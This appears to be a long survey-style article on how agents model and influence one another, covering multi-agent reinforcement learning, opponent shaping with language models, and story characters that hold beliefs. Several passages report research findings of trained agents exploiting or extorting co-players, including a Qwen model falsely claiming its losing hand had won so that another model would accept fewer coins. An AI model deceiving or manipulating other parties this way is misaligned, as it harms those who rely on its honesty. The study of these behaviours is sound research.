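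| How the agents learned | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through signals | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat ordinary learning, but none beat the earlier method in both games, though that method requires agents to see one another's rewards. In the "actions" version, the software reads the probabilities directly from the other agents' networks. In the last version, each agent trains its own network to predict the other agents' moves from their past moves, and uses it to estimate how they would have reacted to a different action. Because these predictions are poor for agents out of sight, an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents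 it can see.

One agent in Cleanup learned to influence others by moving only when it was going after an apple and otherwise standing still. Its movement therefore signalled to other agents that there were apples beyond their field of view.

In the "signals" version, agents could also send abstract symbols, and the influence reward trained them to choose which symbol to send. Jaques and colleagues argue that this kind of influence should help the listener, because the listener learns only from its own reward in the game and will come to ignore symbols that don't help it. Across 100 training set-ups, agents who were more open to influence tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is only modest evidence, since well-tuned set-ups may have produced both more influence and higher rewards. The argument also depends on repeated contact, because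 an agent that will never meet the listener again loses no influence by misleading it.

Influence through actions has no such safeguard. In a small test, one agent could either eat apples or first let another agent out of a box. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trials. Opening the box helped the other agent, but the reward was for changing that agent's behaviour. An agent could earn the same reward by blocking a corridor so that its neighbour had to turn back. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also points out that the reward does not depend on whether influence benefits either side.

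One remedy is to reward only influence in a chosen direction. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models playing a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to identify a hidden imposter. After each message, the software measured how the other crewmates would vote and rewarded the speaker if they had become surer of the real imposter. Crewmates trained with this reward, and also trained to predict the imposter, won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

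Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, likewise found that the choice of reward matters. Models rewarded only for winning learned erratically, and in the party game Werewolf their average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. Models did learn to steer other players' votes when the reward measured that effect directly. However, the hidden villains in these games win by misdirecting votes, so the skill is useful to either side.

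### Shaping what the other side learns

The influence reward is based on what another agent does next, whereas in opponent shaping an agent acts to influence what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA and tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Foerster and colleagues' version, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. In any single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Over many rounds, a player can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by responding to it. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which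 a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Ordinary learners seldom discover this, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine how the two players behave, and V₁ and V₂ the rewards they can expect. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes its parameters by δ∇₁V₁, a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is about to take a step like this, and maximises the reward it will get afterwards. Its own step becomes

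change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where η is the size of the opponent's step. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ is how much player 1 would gain if player 2 changed its behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how player 1's behaviour alters what player 2 learns. The term is therefore player 1's indirect gain from teaching player 2 something.

In an example with invented numbers, θ₁ is how faithfully player 1 copies the other player's last move, θ₂ is how much player 2 cooperates, and both step sizes are 1. Copying more slightly lowers player 1's immediate payoff, because player 1 passes up chances to exploit a cooperator, so ∇₁V₁ is −0.4. Player 1 gains 2 for each unit of extra cooperation, and each unit of copying adds 0.5 to the amount of cooperation player 2 learns. LOLA's added term is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which brings the total gradient to 0.6. Because the total is positive, a LOLA player copies more,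 whereas a naive learner would follow only the −0.4 and copy less.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 points per round, because both players almost always defected. Pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive pairs. The tit-for-tat play surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), since nobody had told the agents about that strategy.

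When a LOLA player met a naive learner, the LOLA player averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two naive learners playing each other got −1.99 each in that comparison, so the naive learner benefited from being shaped, though less than the LOLA player did.

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, which a real opponent is unlikely to reveal, so Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from the opponent's moves. In the Coin Game, players can take coins of their own colour or take the other player's coins, which penalises that player. LOLA players with access to the opponent's parameters picked their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them. Naive learners picked coins regardless of colour.

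A LOLA player also assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such players "arrogant" because they expect to shape their opponent without having to adapt to being shaped. PsychSim's agents make a similar mistake when they assume that others follow fixed rules. Correcting LOLA's assumption did not help in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that correctly assumed its opponent was using LOLA averaged −1.17, whereas two ordinary LOLA players got −1.04 each.

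### Language models that shape and get shaped

LOLA's calculation is impractical for language models because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping, in which the shaper doesn't have to calculate how its opponent learns. The shaper plays several episodes in a row against an opponent that learns after each one, and is trained to maximize its total reward across all of them. A move that lowers the shaper's reward now can still raise its total if it teaches the opponent a habit that helps the shaper in later episodes.

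*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and answered with a single letter for each move. The opponent learned after every 20-round episode, and the shaper only after every five episodes. The shaper's prompt gave the last moves and a running count of each outcome.

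They used four classic games. In matching pennies, one player wins exactly what the other loses. In chicken, going straight is the better choice if the other player swerves, but disastrous if neither does. In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. The table shows the average reward per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
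|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players want the same outcome, so the shaper did best by leading its opponent to it. In chicken, the players' joint reward stayed at about 4, and the shaper took most of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint reward rose from 2.00 to 4.06, but the opponent lost nine-tenths of what it would have earned against an ordinary learner. A rise in joint reward therefore does not prove that the influenced player benefited.

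In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. It held steady at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally cooperated even less. An ordinary learner given a similar summary of past moves did not exploit its opponent in this way, so the effect came from training over several rounds of the opponent's learning.

Changing the shaper's goal was enough to change the outcome. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's highest payoff, the pair learned to cooperate and the opponent's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, but then the shaper's best choice was to cooperate while its opponent defected, which gave the opponent no reason to cooperate.

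These results come from one small model that could say only one letter at a time. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, worked with larger models and richer games. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even models that had started out fairly cooperative. They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each of player 1's moves:

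weight = A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)

A₁(t) and A₂(t) measure how much better than expected the move at time t turned out for each player. The sum covers player 1's earlier moves, so it measures how well player 1 has been doing lately. β sets the strength of the effect, and γ makes older moves count for less.

Suppose cooperating lowers player 1's reward by 0.5 and raises player 2's by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If player 1 has been doing well and the sum is 2, the weight is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so training encourages cooperation. If player 1 has been doing badly and the sum is −2, the weight is −1.5, so training discourages it. The model learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model trained with the added term earned 2.96 per round against itself. Without the term, it earned 1.0, the reward for mutual defection.

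Piche and colleagues also trained models specifically to beat another model. In a game about dividing coins, a Qwen model with ordinary training learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning. How much each player valued the coins depended on who held the better hand in rock-paper-scissors, and the Qwen model sometimes claimed that its losing hand had won. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The same kind of training produced cooperation when the opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, because greed brought no benefit against that opponent.

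The shaped models took some advantage of partners who always cooperated in the coin game, earning 44.9 points per round to the partners' 37.1. The training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed.

### When both sides can shape

A shaper exploits an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, but two shapers often end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, explain why by training small sequence models, which predict what comes next, as language models do. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

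An agent that adapts like this is open to extortion, in which the other player rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going and takes most of the benefit. Weis and colleagues confirmed this by freezing one adaptive agent and training a second against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. They then trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, and gradually both did.

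Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, agents met only other learners, so they had no need to work out whom they were playing. In the other, the researchers told each agent its opponent's strategy or type at the start. Uncertainty about the opponent thus helped produce cooperation, because agents had to become adaptable, which left them open to influence. But once a language model is trained, identifying its opponent can make it cooperate less. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model playing against fixed strategies defected much more often once it had correctly identified the opponent's type.

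A single agent can both exploit and cooperate. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to discover a learning rule, DUOS, that uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%.

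To check that shaping caused this, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so DUOS had drawn it into cooperating by continually changing its own behaviour. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned much like an ordinary learner and did no shaping, probably because the researchers had allowed its rule too little freedom there.

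Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In training games between copies, Lee and colleagues gave each player the average of both players' rewards, so self-interest alone may not explain the cooperation.

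## Story characters that act on their models of one another

A writer can start with a plot and find characters to carry it out, or start with characters and see what they do. Aristotle ranked character below action, while the twentieth-century playwriting teacher Lajos Egri thought that good characters produce the plot themselves. In *Interactive Drama Authoring with Plot and Character*, Si, Marsella and Riedl describe two kinds of story software, one that starts with plot and one that starts with characters.

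In character-first software, the author gives each character goals and a model of the other characters, then lets the characters act on them. Every action has a motive, and the characters can respond when a player does something unexpected. But nobody has planned an ending, and characters who act sensibly can end the story early. A thief who is sensible about risk will see the guard and leave. Two lovers who understand each other well will clear up in the first scene a misunderstanding that was meant to last the whole story. Si, Marsella and Riedl concede that characters left to themselves often fail to produce a well-structured or interesting story.

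### Working backwards from a script

In *Thespian* (Si, Marsella and Pynadath, 2005), the story's author first writes the plot as one or more linear scripts, much like scenes in a play. A fitting algorithm then looks for goal weights that would lead each character to choose its scripted actions of its own accord. The characters are PsychSim agents, like the bully and his teacher, but a person can take over any role.

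Thespian's first scenes were for the Tactical Language Training System, a game that teaches soldiers Arabic. The player is an army sergeant who walks into a village café and has to find out who runs the town. An old man there is happy to help, but a young man is more worried about the town's safety. If the sergeant asks questions without introducing himself properly, the young man may accuse him of working for the CIA.

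The young man wants to be safe, to be liked and to follow social norms. The algorithm goes through the script one action at a time. Whenever he acts, it adds a constraint for each thing he could have done instead:

reward(scripted action) ≥ reward(alternative)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accusing the sergeant changes the young man's safety, likability and norm-following by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.1, and that answering politely changes them by 0, 0.2 and 0.1. If the script has him make the accusation, his weights must satisfy

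0.4w₁ − 0.2w₂ − 0.1w₃ ≥ 0.2w₂ + 0.1w₃

which simplifies to w₁ ≥ w₂ + 0.5w₃. He has to care about safety at least as much as he cares about being liked, plus half as much as he cares about norms.

| Weights on safety, likability and norms | Value of accusing | Value of answering politely | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.075 | Accuses |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.110 | Answers politely |
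| 1.0, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.385 | 0.015 | Accuses |

The first row shows the weights that Si and colleagues initially gave the young man. The weights in the middle row violate the constraint. The last row shows the weights their algorithm arrived at for the real scene.

A second script, in which the sergeant introduces himself and the young man helps, narrows the choice of weights. Accusing such a visitor gains the young man very little safety, say 0.02, so he will help as long as w₁ ≤ 20w₂ + 10w₃. The weights in the last row still satisfy this condition, since 1.0 is less than 1.5. A young man who cared only about safety would not fit the script, because he would accuse everybody.

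Usually many sets of weights satisfy all the constraints, and either the software or the author picks one. Sometimes no set satisfies them all. If the script has the young man insult the sergeant, and an insult makes him less safe, less liked and less proper than keeping quiet, no positive weights will make him do it. Thespian reports that it cannot fit the character. The author can rewrite the scene or change how actions affect the world, for example so that insults scare strangers away. Si and colleagues attribute such failures to flaws in the story or the script. The author may also have left out a goal, such as pride, that would make the insult worthwhile.

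Fitting can also leave the characters wrong about one another. The author's starting weights for the young man also serve as the other characters' beliefs about him, so after fitting, the old man may still think the young man is more easygoing than he really is. The author can update the old man's beliefs and run the fitting again, or keep the mistake if it makes a better scene.

Si and colleagues tried out the café scene with players who ranged from very rude to excessively polite, and found that the characters stayed true to their personalities. They did not ask an audience what it thought. A writer could not yet set up a new story alone, because someone still had to program how each action changes the world.

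### Moving characters into other stories

A Thespian character's personality consists only of goals, so an author can move it to another story. Si and colleagues fitted a second cast to the Grimms' tale of the fisherman and his wife, in which an enchanted fish grants the wife's ever larger wishes until she asks to be God. They then gave the fish the goals of the old man in the café story, and it granted every request. When the fisherman replaced the young man in the café story, he did not question the sergeant's identity even when the sergeant was somewhat rude, because safety mattered little to him.

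In another swap, Si and colleagues gave the greedy wife her husband's goals, the most important of which was to be loved, but she still demanded things from the fish. In this story, a character feels more loved when someone agrees to its requests. The wife's model of her husband predicted that he would always agree, so she asked for palaces to get his agreement. To stop her, Si and colleagues had to add a rule that lowered her self-esteem whenever he went to the fish for her.

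This came from her goals together with her model of her husband, and her goals alone would not have predicted it. An author who sets both by hand could easily miss it. It also makes her more interesting than the wife in the Grimms' version, which is an argument for letting characters surprise their author.

### Steering the story while it runs

Scripts control the story before it starts, but a player can still take it in a direction the author didn't anticipate. Directorial control means steering the story as it unfolds, and Si and colleagues suggested two ways to do it. A separate director agent could watch the story and instruct the characters, who would have the added goal of obeying the director. Alternatively, there could be no director, and the characters could have dramatic goals of their own.

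Instructions can make characters act against their nature, so a careful director would change their circumstances or beliefs instead. Suppose the wolf in a Little Red Riding Hood story should leave the girl alone when they first meet and eat her later. He puts a weight of 0.3 on being fed and 0.6 on being safe. Eating her would raise how well fed he is by 0.6. With woodcutters nearby, it would also lower his safety by 0.5, so attacking is worth 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12 and he walks on. If he thinks the woodcutters have gone home, he expects to lose only 0.2 in safety, and attacking is worth 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. The director can bring about the later scene by sending the woodcutters home, or just by letting the wolf believe they have left. His goals are the same in both scenes, so the audience sees him as a consistent character.

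A director could also adjust the wolf's weights during the story, but only within limits. The wolf has already walked past the girl, which implies that 0.6 times his weight on food is no more than 0.5 times his weight on safety. New weights that break this inequality would make his earlier restraint inexplicable. The director can therefore use the fitting algorithm's constraints to set up the cast and to keep later changes consistent with what the characters have already done.

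*Interactive Drama Authoring with Plot and Character* proposes a further division of labour, in which a planner outlines the plot and Thespian fits the characters' goals to it. Narrative planners such as Sabre search for the entire sequence of events.

### Choosing the action that others will feel most

Improvising actors have no script, yet they produce better scenes than people in ordinary conversation, partly because they look for dramatic things to do. In *If I were you*, Aylett and Louchart (2008) tried to build this habit into software characters, using an action's emotional impact on other characters as a stand-in for its dramatic interest.

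Aylett and Louchart's characters ran on FAtiMA, an architecture based on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from judging how events affect one's goals. An ordinary FAtiMA character chooses the action associated with its strongest emotion. Aylett and Louchart added a second round of appraisal and called the method double appraisal. The character considers the actions that suit its current emotions, imagines each one happening to itself, and picks the one that would provoke the strongest emotion. It does this with a copy of its emotional state so that imagining being punched, for example, doesn't upset it.

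For example, an angry explorer might be inclined to complain about her rival or to point a gun at him, with a slight preference for complaining. She then imagines herself as the target of each action. The complaint would irritate her, but the gun would terrify her, so she points the gun at him. A timid explorer would not consider the gun, because it would not be among the actions that suit her feelings.

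This is simulation theory in its simplest form. The character assumes that others would react as it would, so it will misjudge a rival who enjoys danger. Aylett and Louchart therefore also built a version that reads the actual emotional states of everyone present instead of inferring them.

To compare the versions, they wrote a scenario about five quarrelsome characters exploring an Egyptian pyramid that contains an alien spaceship. The software generated every possible version of one short scene, which gave five different stories. Of the 46 participants, 16 read complete stories and 30 made decisions for one of the characters. The readers also saw the stories padded with neutral actions to the same length, in case people preferred longer ones.

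Participants put the story from the original FAtiMA characters last, both when they ranked the stories and when they marked them for dramatic interest. The ranking, by 15 people, was statistically significant (p below 0.01). The evidence from the marks, given by all 46, was weaker. Its p-value of 0.09 counted as significant only because Aylett and Louchart had set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. Reading the others' real emotions made no clear difference. Aylett and Louchart concluded that almost all the benefit came from considering other characters' feelings at all, however inaccurately.

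The study used only five stories from one scene, so participants may have liked something about a particular story that had little to do with how the software chose its actions. If the result holds more widely, characters need to predict each other's reactions much less accurately for drama than for persuasion, because a character who misjudges how someone will react to an insult can still start a fight.

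### Characters that guess at beliefs in conversation

Thespian's characters chose among actions that a programmer had defined, and FAtiMA's characters followed rules for what to feel. Language-model characters can talk about anything, so nobody can list in advance everything the other speaker might believe. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had the model list these possible beliefs during the conversation.

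In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one agent has a set of beliefs, desires and intentions drawn from a recorded human dialogue, and its partner has to work out what they are. The partner keeps up to three guesses, with confidences that add up to 100%. Before each reply, it uses its best guess to predict what the first agent will say, then scores how closely the prediction matches the real remark. It also considers what would follow if the guess were wrong, a step the researchers call counterfactual reflection.

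In one conversation, an agent regrets not having spent more time with its dog while the dog was alive. Its partner expected it to say next that it would try to focus on the good times. Instead it said that it was considering professional help for its grief. The partner revised its list of beliefs as follows:

| What the partner thinks the grieving agent believes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time with loved ones is important | 50% | 55% |
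| Professional help is a way to process grief | not listed | 30% |
| It took its time with the dog for granted | 30% | 10% |
| Expressing regret can bring sympathy | 20% | 5% |

The revision is sensible, but the model wrote these percentages as text rather than calculating them with Bayes' rule. It also kept four beliefs when its instructions allowed three, and labelled the last one as new although it had appeared before.

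Yang and colleagues tested the method on conversations about emotional support and on attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. They counted a conversation as a success if the first agent decided within ten turns that its partner had understood it.

| Model and task | Success without tracking | Success with tracking and counterfactual reflection | Average turns, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
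| GPT-3.5, support | 41% | 53% | 6.72, 6.59 |
| GPT-4, support | 43% | 55% | 6.53, 5.80 |
| GPT-3.5, persuasion | 38% | 44% | 6.32, 5.79 |
| GPT-4, persuasion | 45% | 55% | 5.51, 5.25 |

Asking the model for its best guess each turn, without checking predictions, hardly helped and in one case made results slightly worse. The full method improved results in all four rows, but each figure is based on only about 100 conversations, so a 12-point difference could be chance.

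A bigger weakness is that the first agent, itself a language model, decided whether a conversation had succeeded by judging whether its partner had understood it. Human annotators often disagreed with these judgements, whose precision ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 for GPT-4 with the full method. The partner's guesses about beliefs, desires and intentions were also unreliable, with a precision of at most 0.55. In some conversations counted as successful, the partner may therefore have misunderstood the first agent, which makes the success rate a poor measure of theory of mind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models by now, and conversations between two agents have no plot that could go wrong.

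Later role-playing models reason in similar steps. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) has the model consider the other person's mental state, then what its own character would feel, and then what the character would try to achieve. The last step allows impulsive or unwise choices that suit the character, much as FAtiMA's first round of appraisal keeps an explorer's actions in line with her temper.

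### Characters that know too much

Unlike a Thespian agent, a language model playing a character is usually given the whole scene, including things its character missed. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether characters keep to what they could have known. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears a pair of mechanics using that language to discuss a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A companion then wants to know what they were talking about, and the character mentions the mirror.

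Characters might name the right object by luck, so Zhang wrote a twin of each scene in which only the hidden fact differed. To remove the effect of guessing, Zhang subtracted how often replies named the twin's fact from how often they named their own scene's fact. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the fact was spoken in a language the character did not know and 72 points when the character could not hear it. When four of the models had to choose between two places for a character to search, the hidden fact also shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

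When asked directly whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but the leak was just as large in the scenes where they answered correctly. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech and then mentioned its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Zhang suspects that the models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader. Models leaked nearly as much when the prompt asked them to act as the scene's author and write the line.

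Five of the six proprietary models in the study, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked. But whether a model leaked sometimes depended on details of the prompt. Leaks of unheard speech by Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, rose from zero to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from zero to 21 points when several features of the prompt changed together.

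Zhang's most reliable fix was to withhold the secret from the model. Software that tracks what each character can perceive replaced a hidden event with what the character would notice, such as that Alex seems to be putting something away. Across the open-weight models, this reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero, and characters still used what they were allowed to know. The short program that passes the Sally test uses the same solution.

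*Staying In Character* (2026) tags each fact in a novel with the characters who can know it. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) presents NarraWorld, a memory system for new fiction that stores the facts of the story separately from each character's beliefs. If Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is out, he looks in the drawer in the next scene, finds it empty and asks Mara about the key. If the memory held only the latest facts, he would go straight to the book.

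The researchers tested NarraWorld on stories of at least 40,000 words, which a language model scored out of 100. The full system scored 90.2. Without the characters' private beliefs it scored 86.0, about one point more than a writing model that was given the entire story so far. Removing the links that connect events into scenes and plotlines lowered the score more, to 81.1, so keeping track of the plot mattered more than the beliefs did. Human readers also preferred the full system, giving it 84.5 against 80.1 for the model with the entire story.

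### Keeping a cast of language models moving

Language-model characters also neglect the plot when left to themselves. Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, built a story generator called Magnet in which each character proposes its next action. A critic sends back proposals that are vague, repetitive or out of character, and a narrator turns the best of the rest into prose. The characters began to repeat themselves after about 15 steps, so Magnet also uses directorial control, applied through the story's goals. It replaces any goal the characters have not reached by that point, and every 40 steps it moves the story into new territory, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family.

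Two language models acting as editors made an average of 86 criticisms of each 100-page Magnet story, compared with 105 and 106 for two other multi-agent systems and 201 for a single model writing alone. Magnet scored less than one point above its best rival on a 100-point quality scale. Each average covers only five stories. The researchers checked a sample of the criticisms without knowing which system had written the story, and agreed with 84% of them.

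Magnet's characters have their own personalities and goals, but they all share one record of the story. When a character named Lucia reveals a letter she has been hiding, the entry for whether she is withholding evidence changes from true to false. The design has no separate record for a character who was out of the room and still thinks there is no letter.

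## Planning stories in which characters hold false beliefs

Characters who choose their own actions, such as Thespian's, may never reach the ending their author wants. A narrative planner avoids this by choosing every character's actions. It is a single program that has complete information about the story world and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the author's goal. Each action has to make sense for the character who takes it, given what that character wants and believes.

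### From goals to beliefs

In 2010, Mark Riedl and R. Michael Young introduced intentional planning, in which each action must serve a goal of the character who takes it as well as the author's ending. Stephen Ware and colleagues later allowed characters' plans to fail, so a man who wants medicine can set off for the market even if somebody stops him on the way. But the characters in these planners knew everything. Farrell (2022), in *Don't Give Me That Story!*, gives the example of Ann, who leaves her desk to get coffee. While she is at the coffee shop, Bob puts a coffee on her desk, and she goes straight back and drinks it. Intentional planning allows this because walking back does get her coffee, but a reader will wonder how she knew it was there. An author could write rules about who believes there is coffee where, but would need similar rules for every other fact in the story. Shirvani,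 Ware and Farrell (2017), in *A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning*, built beliefs into the planner's model instead. In each state, every character has a link to the state he or she believes is real. That state has links of its own, so beliefs can be nested to any depth.

The main example is a version of *Treasure Island*. Jim Hawkins needs the pirate Long John Silver to take him to the island, but Silver thinks the treasure doesn't exist. Hawkins spreads a rumour that it is buried there. Silver then agrees to sail, planning to let Hawkins dig up the treasure and then take it from him. In the finished story Hawkins escapes with the treasure, so Silver's plan is there only to explain why he agreed to the voyage.

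To check the model, Shirvani and colleagues asked people to read three short stories and answer questions about what the characters believed, including what they believed about one another's beliefs. In one story, thieves mark Ali Baba's door, and he puts the same mark on the guardhouse to mislead them. According to the slides for *A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning*, the model with nested beliefs matched 100% of the readers' answers. A model in which characters assume that everyone shares one set of public beliefs matched 49%, and one with all-knowing characters matched 44%. The 100% is for an updated version of the model, and the analysis left out questions on which readers disagreed, so the model may do less well on new stories.

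In *Combining Intentionality and Belief*, Shirvani, Farrell and Ware (2018) tested which plans readers find sensible. They generated thousands of plans for a pirate named Marley to get a treasure, and showed people two at a time. Readers preferred plans that fitted both her goals and her beliefs over the rest (p = 0.011). Plans that fitted only one did no better than plans that fitted neither.

The same researchers built a fishing contest in which either competitor could secretly swap the two bags of fish before the judge counted them. A computer-controlled crook might catch nothing, expecting the player to fill a bag that he could swap for his own. Of the 82 players whose data the researchers used, 72 said the crook's behaviour made sense. They found him harder to anticipate, and only 28 won.

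### The parts of a Sabre story

*Sabre* (Ware and Siler, 2021) turns this model into a working planner. In its running example, Tom has one coin and wants to bring his grandmother some medicine. He starts at her cottage. At the market, a merchant sells medicine and a sword for one coin each, and an armed guard looks out for criminals. An armed bandit, who wants coins and medicine, waits at her camp. A crossroads connects the cottage, market and camp.

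An author describes such a world to Sabre using these parts:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Records something that can change | Tom's location, or how many coins he has |
| Action | Changes fluents if certain conditions hold | The bandit attacks Tom, if she is alive and they are in the same place |
| Consenting characters | Lists who needs a reason for the action | Only the bandit for an attack, but both Tom and the merchant for a sale |
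| Observation rule | Determines who sees the action | Everyone at the crossroads sees an attack there |
| Trigger | Makes a change that happens automatically | Two characters in the same place notice each other |
| Utility | Scores each state for a character or the author | The merchant's score is her number of coins, or zero if she is a criminal |

The author's utility is separate from the characters'. In this story it is 2 if Tom is at the cottage with the medicine, 1 if he is dead and 0 otherwise. Sabre therefore accepts a story in which Tom dies, unless the author sets a minimum utility of 2.

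Characters update their beliefs when they observe an action and otherwise keep them unchanged. If the bandit kills Tom at the crossroads, the guard at the market still thinks Tom is alive. If the guard had been at the crossroads, he would know that Tom was dead, the bandit would know that he knew, and so on without end. Sabre needs to store only the finitely many beliefs that could affect a later event, an observation or somebody's utility.

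A character who sees an action believes its effect has occurred only if they think the conditions for that effect hold. In this world, an attack kills only if the attacker is armed. A guard who wrongly thinks the bandit has no sword could watch her kill Tom and still believe he is alive, unless the author has added a trigger for noticing a death.

Characters can also see something happen that they thought was impossible. Suppose the guard believes the bandit is dead and then sees her attack Tom. Sabre first corrects the guard's beliefs to make the attack possible, so the guard now believes the bandit is alive, and then adds the results of the attack. No one can plan an action that would surprise them in this way, because a plan may contain only actions that its planner believes will be possible.

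### What counts as an explanation

Let β(c, s) be the state that character c believes the world is in when it is really in state s. Let α(plan, s) be the state that results from carrying out a plan from s, including any triggers, and let u(c, s) be c's utility in s. An action in state s has an explanation for c if there is a plan that meets five conditions:

1. The plan begins with that action.
2. The plan is possible from β(c, s), the state c believes in.
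3. c expects to gain from it, so u(c, α(plan, β(c, s))) > u(c, β(c, s)).
4. Every later action in the plan has an explanation of its own, in the state that c expects at that point, for each character who must consent to it.
5. No shorter plan made by leaving out steps meets these conditions and gives c the same utility or more.

In Sabre, an action needs an explanation for every character who must consent to it. A finished story must be possible in the story's real world, raise the author's utility and contain only actions with explanations. Sabre also rejects a story if removing some of its actions would leave a valid story.

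Tom's first step towards the market passes this test. He can imagine a plan in which he walks to the crossroads and on to the market, buys the medicine and walks home. He believes every step is possible, and the plan would get him what he wants. The merchant must also agree to the sale. At the start she wrongly believes that Tom has no money, so she has no reason to expect a sale. But Tom can predict that she will see his coin when he arrives and agree to sell because she wants the coin. He can't plan on her giving him the medicine for free, because she would gain nothing.

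The fifth condition rules out plans with unnecessary steps. Tom can't plan to walk to the market, go home, return to the market and then buy the medicine, because he could leave out the first round trip.

Conditions 2 and 3 depend on what the character believes, so a plan that cannot succeed in reality can still explain an action. If the merchant had sold the medicine to someone else that morning without Tom knowing, Tom would still set off and be disappointed at the market. If condition 3 were evaluated in the real state instead, he would stay at home for no reason a reader could see.

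### An ambush at the crossroads

Suppose the bandit knows that Tom has a coin and that his cottage is locked, so she cannot rob him there. In the version of the story in *Speeding up Narrative Planning with Causal Width Search and Pruning* (Birchmeier and Ware, 2025), characters can take things from people who have been killed. The definition then allows a three-action story in which the bandit walks to the crossroads, Tom walks there too, and the bandit kills him.

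The bandit's first step needs an explanation before Tom has gone anywhere. She plans to walk to the crossroads, kill Tom when he gets there and take his coin. Tom's walk is part of this plan, so by the fourth condition it needs an explanation too, and Sabre has to search for one in what the bandit thinks Tom believes.

| Action | Who needs a reason | The reason | Whose beliefs Sabre consults |
|---|---|---|---|
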